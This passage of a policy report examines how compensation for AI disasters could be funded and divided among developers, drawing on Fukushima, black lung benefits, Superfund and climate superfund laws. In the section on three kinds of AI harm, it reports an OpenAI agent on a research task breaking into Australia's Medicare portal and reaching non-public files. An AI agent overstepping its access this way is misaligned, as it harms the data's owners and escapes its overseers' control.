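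In July 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares, which gave it control of the company. TEPCO stopped paying dividends and promised to cut costs by more than ¥3.4 trillion over ten years. Shareholders therefore lost a good deal, but bondholders kept their money. Sadamatsu's *東京電力改革・1F問題委員会の分析* compares the arrangement to Japan's earlier support for Chisso, the chemical company responsible for mercury poisoning at Minamata. The state also kept Chisso in business so that it could go on paying victims.

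### How the estimate grew

Nobody knew in 2011 how much the accident would cost. TEPCO and the corporation estimated compensation at ¥1 trillion in November 2011, ¥1.7 trillion in February 2012 and ¥2.5 trillion by spring 2012. Kanamori (2019), in *原発事故22兆円の負担と債務認識*, traces the official total's subsequent rise to ¥10.5 trillion in 2013 and ¥22 trillion in 2017, as officials recognized new kinds of cost.

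The table breaks down later estimates. The first two rows come from *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The last row comes from a November 2026 report by Japan's Board of Audit, as described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026).

| ¥ trillion | Victims | Decontamination | Waste storage | Decommissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
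| 2016–17 estimate | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 | About 8 |
| 2023 limit on state bonds | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | Not included |
| TEPCO's March 2026 estimate and the audit | 8.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | At least 5.8 |

The 2026 figures are lower mainly because TEPCO's estimate covers only what it can already calculate, while the 2023 limit left room for costs that officials expected later. Auditors expect TEPCO's estimate to rise further. They also warned that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned, according to *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026). TEPCO began test removals of melted fuel only in 2024, after three delays.

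These totals exclude the cost of decontaminating the most heavily contaminated zones. The state normally pays for that work separately, so the spending does not count toward the bonds.

The compulsory cover of ¥120 billion was meant for the first three columns, which total ¥13.8 trillion in the latest estimate. It equals 0.87 percent of that total, or about 0.6 percent of the cost with decommissioning included. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, acknowledges that the required amount is clearly insufficient. Utilities asked for a liability cap with the state paying above it, but did not get one because officials thought neither local residents nor the wider public would accept it.

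### Who is paying it back

By March 2026, TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion, of which ¥7.9 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.7 trillion was for decontamination and waste storage. The state had supplied ¥11.5 trillion. The Treasury had recovered ¥3.6 trillion, or 31 percent, and was still owed ¥7.9 trillion.

General contributions bring in ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion, so other operators and their customers pay nearly two-thirds. Officials justified the charge as mutual insurance against future accidents, but the money is repaying the cost of the Fukushima accident. TEPCO's special contribution varies much more from year to year. It was zero for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed the company into a loss. It was ¥230 billion for 2023 and only ¥40 billion for 2025.

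The rest depends heavily on the stock market, because the government hopes to sell the corporation's TEPCO shares for ¥4 trillion more than it paid. The Board of Audit calculated when repayment of the full ¥15.4 trillion bond limit would end under different assumptions.

| TEPCO's special contribution | Gain from selling shares | Repayment ends in fiscal |
|---|---|---|
| ¥50 billion a year, then ¥100 billion from 2033 | ¥4 trillion | 2050 |
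| Stays at ¥40 billion | ¥4 trillion | 2054 |
| ¥50 billion, then ¥100 billion from 2033 | ¥1.05 trillion | 2059 |
| Stays at ¥40 billion | ¥1.05 trillion | 2065 |

The ¥4 trillion gain requires an average price of ¥1,500 a share, but the average in fiscal 2025 was ¥615. The auditors' figures imply about 3.33 billion shares, which cost ¥1 trillion and would sell for ¥5 trillion at ¥1,500 each. At ¥615 they would sell for about ¥2.05 trillion, so a 59 percent lower price would cut the gain by 74 percent, to about ¥1.05 trillion. The corporation has not sold any shares so far.

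TEPCO is looking for other ways to raise money. It may let outside firms take a majority stake in its non-nuclear business, as Nippon.com's *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) reports. That could bring in cash now, but the new owners would presumably expect a share of the profits that TEPCO uses to pay its special contribution.

None of these schedules includes interest, which taxpayers pay. Interest cost them almost nothing for years because Japan's central bank kept rates at or below zero, and the total from 2011 to March 2026 was ¥50.8 billion. At the average rate of March 2026, 1.287 percent, interest on the present debt costs about twice that total, ¥101.9 billion, each year. If the interest rate stayed at that level and the debt fell steadily to zero by 2050, taxpayers would pay about ¥1.3 trillion in interest. The estimate in an earlier audit, reported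 in The Asahi Shimbun's *Study*, was ¥218 billion.

### What the payments did not restore

TEPCO paid people fairly quickly. By late October 2012, it had paid ¥1.33 trillion (about $17 billion at the time), more than the whole American pool could raise today. Two annual installments from American reactor owners would have raised less than $5 billion.

The process was still hard on claimants. TEPCO's first form was 60 pages long and came with a 160-page guide. TEPCO asked evacuees for receipts and income records, which many had left in the evacuation zone or lost in the tsunami. It simplified the form after public criticism.

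A government committee published guidelines on what counted as damage. They were not binding, but most claimants settled under them instead of going to court. In August 2011 the committee set compensation for the mental anguish of evacuation at ¥100,000 a month (about $1,300), or ¥120,000 for people living in places such as gymnasiums. After six months the amount was to fall to ¥50,000.

The guidelines were broader for businesses. A farmer outside the evacuation zone could claim for lost sales if an ordinary person might reasonably avoid the food out of fear of radiation, even if it was safe. An ice maker in a fishing port could claim because the boats had stopped landing fish. An AI disaster would raise similar questions, such as whether a hospital could claim if it switched off a safe system because a similar one had failed.

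After courts awarded evacuees more than the guidelines provided, the committee expanded the payments for mental suffering in December 2022. By March 2026, about 1.37 million people had received ¥348 billion, an average of about ¥254,000 each. TEPCO had been unable to send forms to about 60,000 others, mostly because it did not know where they lived.

In May 2026, more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees, about 82 percent of them outside Fukushima Prefecture, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). That October, a high court again ordered TEPCO to pay damages. Two months earlier, TEPCO had settled with 176 people who had moved to Hokkaido and apologized for the "irreparable damage" to them. Their leader, Seiichi Nakate, said they had accepted because they were exhausted and called the settlement "far from enough to make up for our indescribable suffering", according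 to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), which reprints a Japan Times report.

A monthly payment makes sense for people who will soon go home, but it is a poor measure of what someone loses when the neighbors scatter, the school closes and the family spends 15 years elsewhere. The guidelines also covered lost property value, so an evacuee could be paid for a house. Even a generous payment to every former resident would not reunite them in their town.

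### What an AI disaster would need

Japan could pay first and collect later because its government could borrow, its other nuclear companies survived, their customers had few alternatives, and everyone could wait decades for repayment. Ordinary AI losses need none of this. For disaster-sized losses, the yearly bill gives a rough idea of how far the method stretches. Repaying a debt D in n equal annual payments at interest rate r costs

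yearly payment = D × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| Loss | Over 25 years without interest | Over 25 years at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.4 billion a year | $0.64 billion a year |
| $100 billion | $4 billion a year | $6.4 billion a year |
| $1 trillion | $40 billion a year | $64 billion a year |

An AI industry with several large, healthy companies could pay the amount in the first row and probably the second, although $6.4 billion is nearly three times the most that American reactor owners would have to pay in a year. For the amount in the third row, the charge on developers would probably have to become a general tax.

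The US government could lend on this scale. Fukushima's ¥13.8 trillion is between 2 and 3 percent of Japan's annual GDP, and the same share of US GDP would be roughly $800 billion. But a cyberattack that disrupted banks and tax collection could make it harder for the government to borrow when victims needed the money. After a civilization-scale loss, the government that would borrow the money and the industry that would repay it might no longer exist.

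Other companies would be less certain to survive an AI disaster than Japan's utilities were to survive Fukushima. Japan had 50 working reactors in 2012, but only 12 were operating in September 2023, after regulators had introduced stricter rules. The utilities kept paying because they also owned other power plants and could charge for the electricity. If regulators responded to an AI disaster by suspending every model with a similar design, competitors could lose income too, and the wrong-way risk facing the responsible developer would spread to them. Retrospective premiums work best when the other firms can still earn money after an accident at one of them.

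Electricity customers were also unusually reliable payers, though even in Japan they could have avoided the charge by switching to new power companies as these entered the market. The government therefore extended the charge to the new companies' customers, as Sadamatsu describes. An AI user could switch to a foreign provider or run a downloaded model. In either case, a government would find it much harder to collect a charge than it would from a power company that needs access to the grid.

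Time is a problem for similar reasons. The slowest of the Board of Audit's schedules ends 54 years after the accident, and it is doubtful that today's AI developers will last that long. A levy on AI sales or computing power would continue if any one company failed, but future firms would then pay for a disaster that happened before they existed.

Japan could also collect from its own utilities because most of the harm and all the operators were inside its borders. A country that suffered a disaster caused by an American model could borrow to help its citizens, but could not easily make American developers repay the loan. Nuclear treaties offer little precedent for sharing such costs. The treaty that the United States has joined would currently add at most about $57 million to the cover for an accident in the United States, which is less than 0.4% of the American pool.

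## Black lung and harms that are hard to attribute

The source of the harm was clear in both the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the release of radiation from Fukushima Daiichi. The cause of a coal miner's failing lungs is harder to prove, because the dust could have come from any of several mines, and smoking could have done the same damage. The United States pays disabled miners under rules that excuse them from much of the usual proof. These rules get money to people who would probably have lost in court, but the program's fund owes almost $6.9 billion more than it has in assets.

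### Why miners could not simply sue

Black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, develops in people who breathe coal dust for years. It gets worse over time, and no treatment reverses it. The disease caused or contributed to about 75,000 American deaths between 1970 and 2016, according to *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

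Black lung is also coming back. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report for Appalachian advocacy groups, cites a federal finding that 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia have the disease, the highest rate since 1978. Miners there now cut through more rock to reach thinner coal seams, and the rock gives off toxic silica dust.

Suppose a man starts mining coal at 20, works for four companies over 23 years and smokes throughout. (GAO found that 23 years was the median proven career among miners who won benefits.) At 60 he is too short of breath to work. In an ordinary lawsuit he would have to prove that dust disabled him and which company exposed him to it. Some of the four companies may no longer exist.

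Black lung symptoms can take years to develop, as NKyTribune's *New rule cracks down on coal companies' abandonment of black lung liabilities* explains, so legal deadlines are also a problem. Virginia's workers' compensation scheme has time limits of three years from a diagnosis and five years from the last harmful exposure. The five-year limit can expire while a retired miner still feels healthy. The federal program instead gives miners three years from when a doctor finds them totally disabled by the disease.

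Many miners could not sue their employers because state laws generally replaced that right with a claim to workers' compensation. When Congress created the federal program in 1969, many state schemes covered black lung poorly or not at all.

### Presumptions in place of proof

To receive federal benefits, a miner has to establish four things:

1. He has black lung disease.
2. It arose at least partly from coal mining.
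3. He is totally disabled.
4. The disease contributed substantially to his disability.

A presumption reduces what a claimant has to prove. Once he shows that certain conditions hold, the law treats the cause as proved unless the other side disproves it.

The Black Lung Benefits Act presumes the second point for miners with at least ten years in coal mining. If a miner has worked at least fifteen years underground, or in a surface mine with similar conditions, and has a disabling breathing impairment, the Act presumes that black lung caused it. That presumption covers the first, second and fourth points.

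A mine operator can rebut the 15-year presumption by showing that the miner does not have black lung from coal mining, or that the disease played no part in his disability. Even if an operator convinced a judge that smoking did 80 percent of the damage and dust did 20 percent, it would still owe full benefits. Congress abolished the presumption for claims filed from 1982 onward and restored it in 2010.

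The presumption is workable because outsiders can check both of its conditions. Doctors can measure how well a miner breathes, and claims examiners can use his Social Security earnings record to check his years underground, so they don't have to rely on the files of a company that may have closed.

The Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024) explains that the responsible operator, the company that must pay, is generally the last one that employed the miner for at least a year and can afford the benefits. If a miner spent 22 years with one company and his final year with another, the second would owe everything. This is hard on the second company, but it means the miner has to pursue only one company for his benefits.

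The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays when nobody can identify a responsible operator or the operator does not pay. It also covers miners whose last coal job ended before 1970, according to Brookings (2021). In fiscal 2025 the fund supported 8,939 beneficiaries and operators supported 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

The benefits are modest and take time to get. In 2026 a miner receives treatment for his lungs plus $9,523 a year if he has no dependents, or $19,045 if he has three or more. For claims that closed between 2013 and 2024, the median wait for a first decision was 0.7 years, and 40 percent of approvals went to appeal, generally because an operator objected. The fund usually pays the miner during the appeal, but he may have to return the money if he loses.

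### How a fund falls behind an industry's past

A disease with a long latency, the delay between exposure and illness, creates a financial problem as well as a legal one. Suppose an industry sells 100 million tons of coal in year 1 and pays a levy of $1 a ton into a compensation fund. Sales then fall by 5 percent a year, but claims stay at $80 million a year because miners who have already breathed the dust keep falling ill. The fund earns 4 percent interest on its savings and pays 4 percent on its debts.

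| Year | Levy ($ million) | Claims ($ million) | Balance at end of year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 81 | 80 | 59 |
| 10 | 63 | 80 | 19 |
| 15 | 49 | 80 | −116 |
| 20 | 38 | 80 | −346 |

The fund has money for ten years and goes into debt in year 11. By year 20 it would have to charge $2.43 a ton just to stop the debt from growing. A levy of $1.17 a ton from the start would have paid for all 20 years. If the managers waited until the money ran out, they would need $1.69 a ton for the remaining nine years. The higher price would probably drive away some customers and shrink the base further.

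Congress created the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund in 1977 to move the cost of black lung from taxpayers to the coal industry, so from the start it had to pay for dust that miners had inhaled long before. The coal tax that financed the fund was too low to cover these claims. In 1978 it was 50 cents a ton for underground coal and 25 cents for surface coal. Congress raised it in steps to $1.10 and 55 cents in 1986, with a limit of 4.4 percent of the selling price, but the fund has still borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979. According to an older GAO report, no law limits how much it may borrow.

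By 2008 the debt had reached $12.9 billion. Congress forgave $6.4 billion of it and refinanced the other $6.5 billion with zero-coupon bonds, which the borrower repays with interest in a single payment at the end. The Treasury's accounts for the fund, *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2024), list one bond due every September until 2040. The payment was $268 million for 2025 and will be $413 million for 2040, on a bond that originally raised $111 million. The fund was supposed to meet these rising payments from annual surpluses, but Americans bought less domestic coal and tax receipts fell. The fund now takes out one-year loans to make up the difference, and repays them with new ones.

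The tax also fell back to its 1978 rates more than once. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 made the rates of $1.10 and 55 cents permanent from that October, according to the IRS's *Change in Rate for Coal Excise Tax*. However, inflation has removed roughly two-thirds of the value those rates had in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* records that the tax has never raised enough to meet the fund's obligations.

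The Treasury's accounts for fiscal 2024 show where the money goes.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Coal tax | +242.6 |
| Recovered benefit payments | +61.4 |
| Other income | +2.5 |
| Benefits | −159.0 |
| Running costs | −81.2 |
| Interest on debt | −323.5 |
| Result for the year | −257.2 |

Without interest on its debt, the fund would have had a surplus of $66 million. The coal industry was paying enough to cover its current claimants, but not to repay what the fund had borrowed for earlier ones.

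The Department of Labor expects that in fiscal 2027 the coal tax will no longer cover all of the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund's benefits, only its running costs and 44 percent of benefits. The fund would borrow $4.2 billion in one-year loans, mostly to repay $3.8 billion of earlier ones. It would owe $291 million in interest, two and a half times what it pays in benefits.

The number of people in the program, including dependents and those paid by mine operators, has fallen from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500. The decline has not made the fund solvent, because it still owes money it borrowed to pay benefits to people who have since died. The Treasury Department's *Required Supplementary Information* reports that the fund's liabilities exceeded its assets by nearly $6.9 billion on September 30, 2025.

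AI sales are growing, so an AI levy would probably start with a growing base. But the base could shrink later if customers moved to models they run themselves, or if the levy was a percentage of revenue and prices fell faster than use grew. For harms that appear late, the safest time to collect the levy is while people are using the product.

### When the responsible company goes bankrupt

Coal operators that post security can insure themselves instead of buying insurance. For decades the Department of Labor took a company's size as evidence that it could pay. It usually required enough security to cover three to fifteen years of payments on existing awards, and none for future claims. The largest companies tended to post security for the fewest years.

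Beginning in 2014, three large self-insured operators filed for bankruptcy, and about $865 million of their liabilities will end up with the fund. The department then tried scoring each operator's finances, but the scores did not consistently identify the companies heading for trouble. In December 2024 it dropped the scores and required every self-insured operator to post security for 100 percent of its expected present and future liabilities, down from the 120 percent it had first proposed. Companies complained that the necessary bonds would cost far more than the department thought, but none of them submitted a quote.

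The requirement may not last. Congressional Democrats believed that the Department of Labor was not enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). In July 2026 the department's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026) proposed self-insurance rules that would repeal the 100 percent requirement, according to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026).

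An AI developer that insured itself through a captive would raise the same problem. Its value today is weak evidence that it could pay for damage that surfaces in 20 years. There is also little reason to think a regulator would spot failing AI companies more reliably than failing coal companies.

### Three kinds of AI harm

A presumption that AI caused a harm would need a recognizable injury and a measurable exposure, like the miner's failing lungs and his 15 years underground. Some AI harms have both, but many have neither.

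*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The injury was unauthorized access to particular files, and the exposure was one company's agent on one system, so connecting them required no presumption.

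OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). The government was also slow internally, judging by the emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Victims cannot file a claim if they don't know about an intrusion, even when the records are good.

A victim who can prove the intrusion may also have to prove that it caused her loss. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital and copies patients' records, and two years later a criminal uses one patient's details to borrow money in her name. The hospital's logs might show that the agent copied her file, but not whether the criminal got her details from that file or from one of the many other data breaches she has probably been in.

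Investigators of a cyberattack might suspect AI but be unable to find the model. The injury is easy to recognize because the company's files are encrypted and someone is demanding a ransom, but it looks the same whether a person or a model found the way in.

Statistics can help to estimate how many such attacks AI caused in total. If R is the number of attacks divided by the number that would have happened without AI, then

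share of attacks caused by AI = (R − 1)/R

Suppose a country normally has 1,000 attacks a year and has 1,250 in the year after a powerful model comes out. If nothing else changed, AI caused 250 of the attacks, or 20 percent. A court would usually ask whether AI was more likely than not the cause, and to show that with these statistics alone, attacks would have to more than double. All 1,250 victims would therefore lose if they had no other evidence, including the 250 whom AI harmed. A presumption covering every attack that year would compensate all 1,250, though AI harmed only 250 of them.

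Frazier called tracing cyberattacks to AI a big assumption because nobody observes how many attacks would have happened without it. Finding traces of AI in an attack doesn't settle whether the attack depended on AI. A gang might use a model to write the ransom note for a hospital attack it would have carried out anyway. Another gang might rely on a model to find the one flaw that let it in, but leave no sign that it used one.

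Slow social and economic damage is the hardest to attribute. If an illustrator loses half her clients over three years, image generators may be responsible, but so may a weak economy, a change in fashion or a rival who charges less. Nearly everyone she competes with or works for uses AI to some extent, so nobody can measure her exposure the way a claims examiner counts a miner's years in a mine.

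After Deepwater Horizon, the claims facility presumed that the oil had caused any drop in income at most businesses right on the shore. AI's harms have no similar geographic boundary. If the illustrator could claim simply because she works in an affected trade, so could everyone else in it, and the fund would become a kind of unemployment insurance.

Economists might still find that AI had lowered illustrators' average income by, say, 15 percent. That would be a decent argument for taxing AI to fund retraining or income support, which do not require proof of what happened to a particular person, but a poor basis for individual compensation claims.

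### Loose and strict presumptions

Any rule for deciding whether AI caused a harm will produce both false positives, where the fund pays someone AI did not harm, and false negatives, where it refuses to pay someone AI did harm.

Suppose 1,000 companies file claims for cyberattacks, and AI made the difference in 300 of them. Under a loose rule, the fund presumes that AI was the cause whenever investigators find any sign of it, such as a ransom note that a model seems to have written. Of the genuine claims, 90 percent qualify, but so do half of the others. A strict rule requires records showing that a model found or exploited the flaw. Under that rule, 30 percent of the genuine claims qualify and only 1 percent of the others.

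| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine AI victims who receive payment | 270 | 90 |
| Genuine AI victims whom the fund refuses (false negatives) | 30 | 210 |
| Other companies that receive payment (false positives) | 350 | 7 |

The loose rule prevents 180 false negatives but adds 343 false positives. It is the better rule if a legislature thinks wrongly refusing a claim is at least 1.9 times as bad as wrongly paying one.

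That threshold depends heavily on how common genuine cases are. If AI had made the difference in only 50 of the 1,000 attacks, the loose rule would prevent 30 false negatives and add about 466 false positives. A wrongful refusal would then have to be about 16 times as bad as a wrongful payment to justify the loose rule. Nobody has even a rough estimate of how many attacks AI causes, which a legislature would need to choose a rule sensibly.

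A loose rule is easy to defend for coal. Someone who wins a black lung claim by mistake is still a disabled person who spent 15 years underground, and the mistake costs less than $20,000 a year plus medical care. A mistaken payment after a cyberattack might send millions of dollars to a company that had ignored basic security, and easy payments would give other companies less reason to protect themselves. Developers would also pay for a lot of ordinary crime.

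This suggests different rules for different claimants. A legislature could pair a loose presumption with modest fixed payments for people whose health or savings suffered, and require stronger proof from businesses with large losses. Adjusting the rules through trial and error would also help. Congress took nearly 30 years to restore the 15-year presumption, but an agency that published its error estimates could adjust an AI rule much faster.

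### Why AI may be easier to trace than dust

Coal dust has no label identifying its source, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record which account used it, when, what the user asked for, what the model produced and which outside systems an agent contacted. Agents could also carry identifiers that let a website see which system is visiting and who is responsible for it. The website's owner would then have a separate record to compare with the developer's.

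Incident reporting should also help, and the California, New York and Illinois laws all require some, but the definitions may leave gaps. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a term that mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It might not cover a breach like the one in Australia, where an agent read files and hurt nobody.

Another problem is that the company with the most to lose from the evidence holds most of it. The government keeps a miner's earnings record, but an AI victim may have to ask the developer for the logs that would prove her case. A legal presumption could fix this. If a developer had lost or withheld records that the law required it to keep, a court could presume that its model had taken part in the attack. An honest developer could rebut the claim by producing its logs, so the rule would cost it little beyond storage.

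Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. An attacker could use a model in 2026 to hide a flaw in popular software and wait until 2031 to exploit it. The 2026 logs would help investigators only if the developer still had them, but storing everyone's conversations for decades would seriously threaten privacy. Developers could compromise by deleting ordinary conversations early and keeping records of agents' actions on other people's systems much longer.

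None of this works well for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A user can run one on a private computer, keep no logs, remove any identifier and retrain the model until it behaves differently. Police might find the model if they located and seized the computer.

In such a case neither the victim nor the developer has the evidence, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. Under a loose presumption, the developer of a popular open-weight model could owe money for attacks that didn't involve its model. The developer would owe nothing under a strict presumption, even if criminals used the model all the time. A strict presumption would also reward companies for releasing a dangerous model openly, since hosting it would leave them with logs that could be used to prove their liability.

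The black lung fund pays a miner directly when his former employers no longer exist, because a medical examination and his earnings record are enough to tie his illness to coal. After an attack with a downloaded model, the victim may have no equivalent evidence that AI was involved.

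## Dividing charges among AI developers when harm cannot be traced

Suppose investigators prove that AI made a cyberattack possible but cannot tell whose model the attackers used. The logs may be missing, or the traces may fit several models equally well. Any bill would then go partly to developers whose models had nothing to do with the attack. Courts and legislatures have divided the costs of harm in similar situations involving buried waste, a dangerous drug and greenhouse gases. They used a different rule each time, and each rule depends on facts that may not hold for AI.

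### Joint and several liability

Under Superfund, the government can collect a whole cleanup bill from one polluter. That polluter can then sue the others for their shares, which is called contribution. Under the statute, judges divide the bill using "such equitable factors as the court determines are appropriate". Many judges start from a list that Al Gore proposed as a congressman in 1980, which includes how much waste each party contributed, how toxic it was, and how careful and cooperative the party was.

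A polluter can avoid the whole bill by showing a reasonable way to divide the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railroads had leased land to a chemical distributor in Arvin, California. Their parcel made up 19 percent of the site, the distributor used it for 45 percent of its time in business, and the chemicals it spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures:

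0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 6 percent

The trial judge raised his estimate of the railroads' share by half to allow for error, and the US Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9 percent. The distributor was insolvent, so taxpayers had to cover most of the rest. Under joint and several liability, the railroads would have paid this orphan share.

The railroads' land was undisputedly part of the site, but when nobody knows which model caused the harm, no developer has a proven connection to it. A closer precedent is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

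Holding each possible culprit liable for the full harm seems fair for two careless hunters, each of whom was about 50 percent likely to have caused it. But if the models of 20 developers could have carried out an attack, the same rule could make a careful company with a 5 percent chance of being responsible pay for all the harm. Its right to contribution from the other 19 developers would help only if it could find them and they could pay.

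### Market shares

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some of the patients' daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the daughters usually could not find out which one had supplied their mothers' pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, but could not identify which company made the pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay the percentage of her damages that matched its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

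Because the pills are identical, this rule is accurate over many cases. Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of harm. A company with 40 percent of the market probably harmed about 400 of them, and so caused about $400 million of the harm. Under the rule, it pays 40 percent of each of the 1,000 claims, which also comes to $400 million.

Dividing charges by market share is much less accurate when some products are more dangerous than others. If an AI developer has 40 percent of sales, but its models are used in only 10 percent of attacks because they have good safeguards, it would be charged for four times the harm it caused. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to apply market shares to lead paint in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), partly because the manufacturers' pigments differed in formula and toxicity.

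Dividing charges by market share could work well among cloud companies that host the same open-weight model, since they sell nearly identical products. But these companies can also keep logs that help trace harm to one of them, so they are the least likely to need the rule.

The California Supreme Court decided in 1988 that each maker of the drug DES owed only its own share of the damages. If some makers were bankrupt or unknown, victims could not recover those makers' shares from the others.

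### Shares of past emissions

The climate superfund laws divide costs by pollution instead of sales. Vermont's law of 2024 imposes retroactive strict liability on companies that extracted or refined fossil fuels responsible for over a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of Vermont*. New York followed in December 2024 with a fixed total of $75 billion, which it planned to collect over 25 years:

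company's charge = $75 billion × company's emissions / emissions of all liable companies

A company responsible for 5 billion of 100 billion tons of emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*, a law firm's analysis, explains that New York counted emissions from worldwide operations between 2000 and 2024 but excluded companies without sufficient contacts with the state. Because the total was fixed, the remaining companies would have paid the excluded companies' shares.

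Emissions are a better measure of harm than sales, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. AI has no comparable unit. A million words of homework help and a million words of help with malware cost about the same to generate, but the malware help is more dangerous.

Frazier, who modeled his AI superfund on Vermont's law, thought that dividing the charges "may be easier than some think", because a handful of companies had released the most advanced models. He counted 45 foundation models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He also suggested charging large companies whose rapid adoption of AI put many people out of work.

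Frazier compared developers with carmakers, which do not pay for accidents that drivers alone cause but do pay for defective cars. In his view, a developer that cannot make its model resistant to serious misuse should not release it. This is a reasonable argument for making developers pay as a group, but it doesn't settle how much each should pay. A short list of companies makes dividing the charge easier only if someone can also measure each company's share. Frazier's list is already out of date because it left out Anthropic.

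He acknowledged that the plan depends on calculating each company's burden fairly and accurately, and he advised other states to watch Vermont. So far, the clearest lessons have come from New York, which lost twice in federal court in 2026.

On August 31, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrode New York's climate superfund law. An appeals court had ruled in 2021 that New York City could not sue oil companies under state law over global emissions. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that Sannes found "very little daylight" between that lawsuit and the state's charge. She also ruled that charging foreign producers would intrude on federal control of foreign affairs.

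According to *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026), Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result on September 23 and permanently blocked enforcement. New York had planned to send payment notices by June 30, 2028. In Vermont, a judge heard two challenges in March but had not ruled by September 1.

On October 5 the US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which a Colorado city and county are suing oil companies over climate damage. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open after the hearing. A decision may not come until spring, according to Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, and could end every state's attempt to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate costs. The justices could also decide that they lack jurisdiction, which would leave the lower courts divided.

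The Clean Air Act would not preempt a state AI superfund, and Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, though a similar challenge could arise if it did. The foreign affairs ruling is a more immediate concern, because if other courts follow it, a state might be unable to charge a Chinese developer after criminals used its model against the state's hospitals. Gravel2Gavel also points out that a law basing the charge on conduct outside the state may be struck down even if the state spends the money within its borders, and AI developers do most of their training and sales outside any given state. A federal levy would avoid these particular objections.

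### Ten billion dollars among three developers

An allocation key is a rule for turning something measurable into shares of a bill. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack causes $10 billion of damage, and a fund charges three developers, A, B and C. If kᵢ is developer i's share under the key, and K is the combined share of all the developers that the fund can reach, then

charge for developer i = $10 billion × kᵢ/K

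A did 50 percent of the training computation, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. A earned 30 percent of the revenue, B 60 percent and C 10 percent.

| $ billion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By training compute | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| By revenue | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| By compute, if the fund cannot reach C | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| By revenue, if the fund cannot reach C | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 |

Changing only the key doubles B's bill. After a disaster, each company would lobby for the key that charged it least, so a legislature should choose the key beforehand.

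The last two rows divide C's orphan share between A and B. The fund could instead leave victims short by that amount, which is $2 billion under the compute key, or ask taxpayers to pay it. Charging A and B gives them a reason to want C properly insured, but they have little influence over whether a foreign rival is. This approach also gives a large company a reason to put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. The fund could prevent this by charging whoever controls the subsidiary.

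Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, and the bills that identify frontier models by compute already require someone to count it. A charge based on compute would apply even to developers that give their models away. But it would not account for a model's safeguards, and a company could be charged for a huge model that it never released.

Developers can also fairly easily game charges based on compute. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which often preserves much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. If C hid half its training compute, its bill would fall from $2 billion to $1.1 billion, and A and B would pay the difference. A foreign government might refuse to let auditors check how much compute a developer used.

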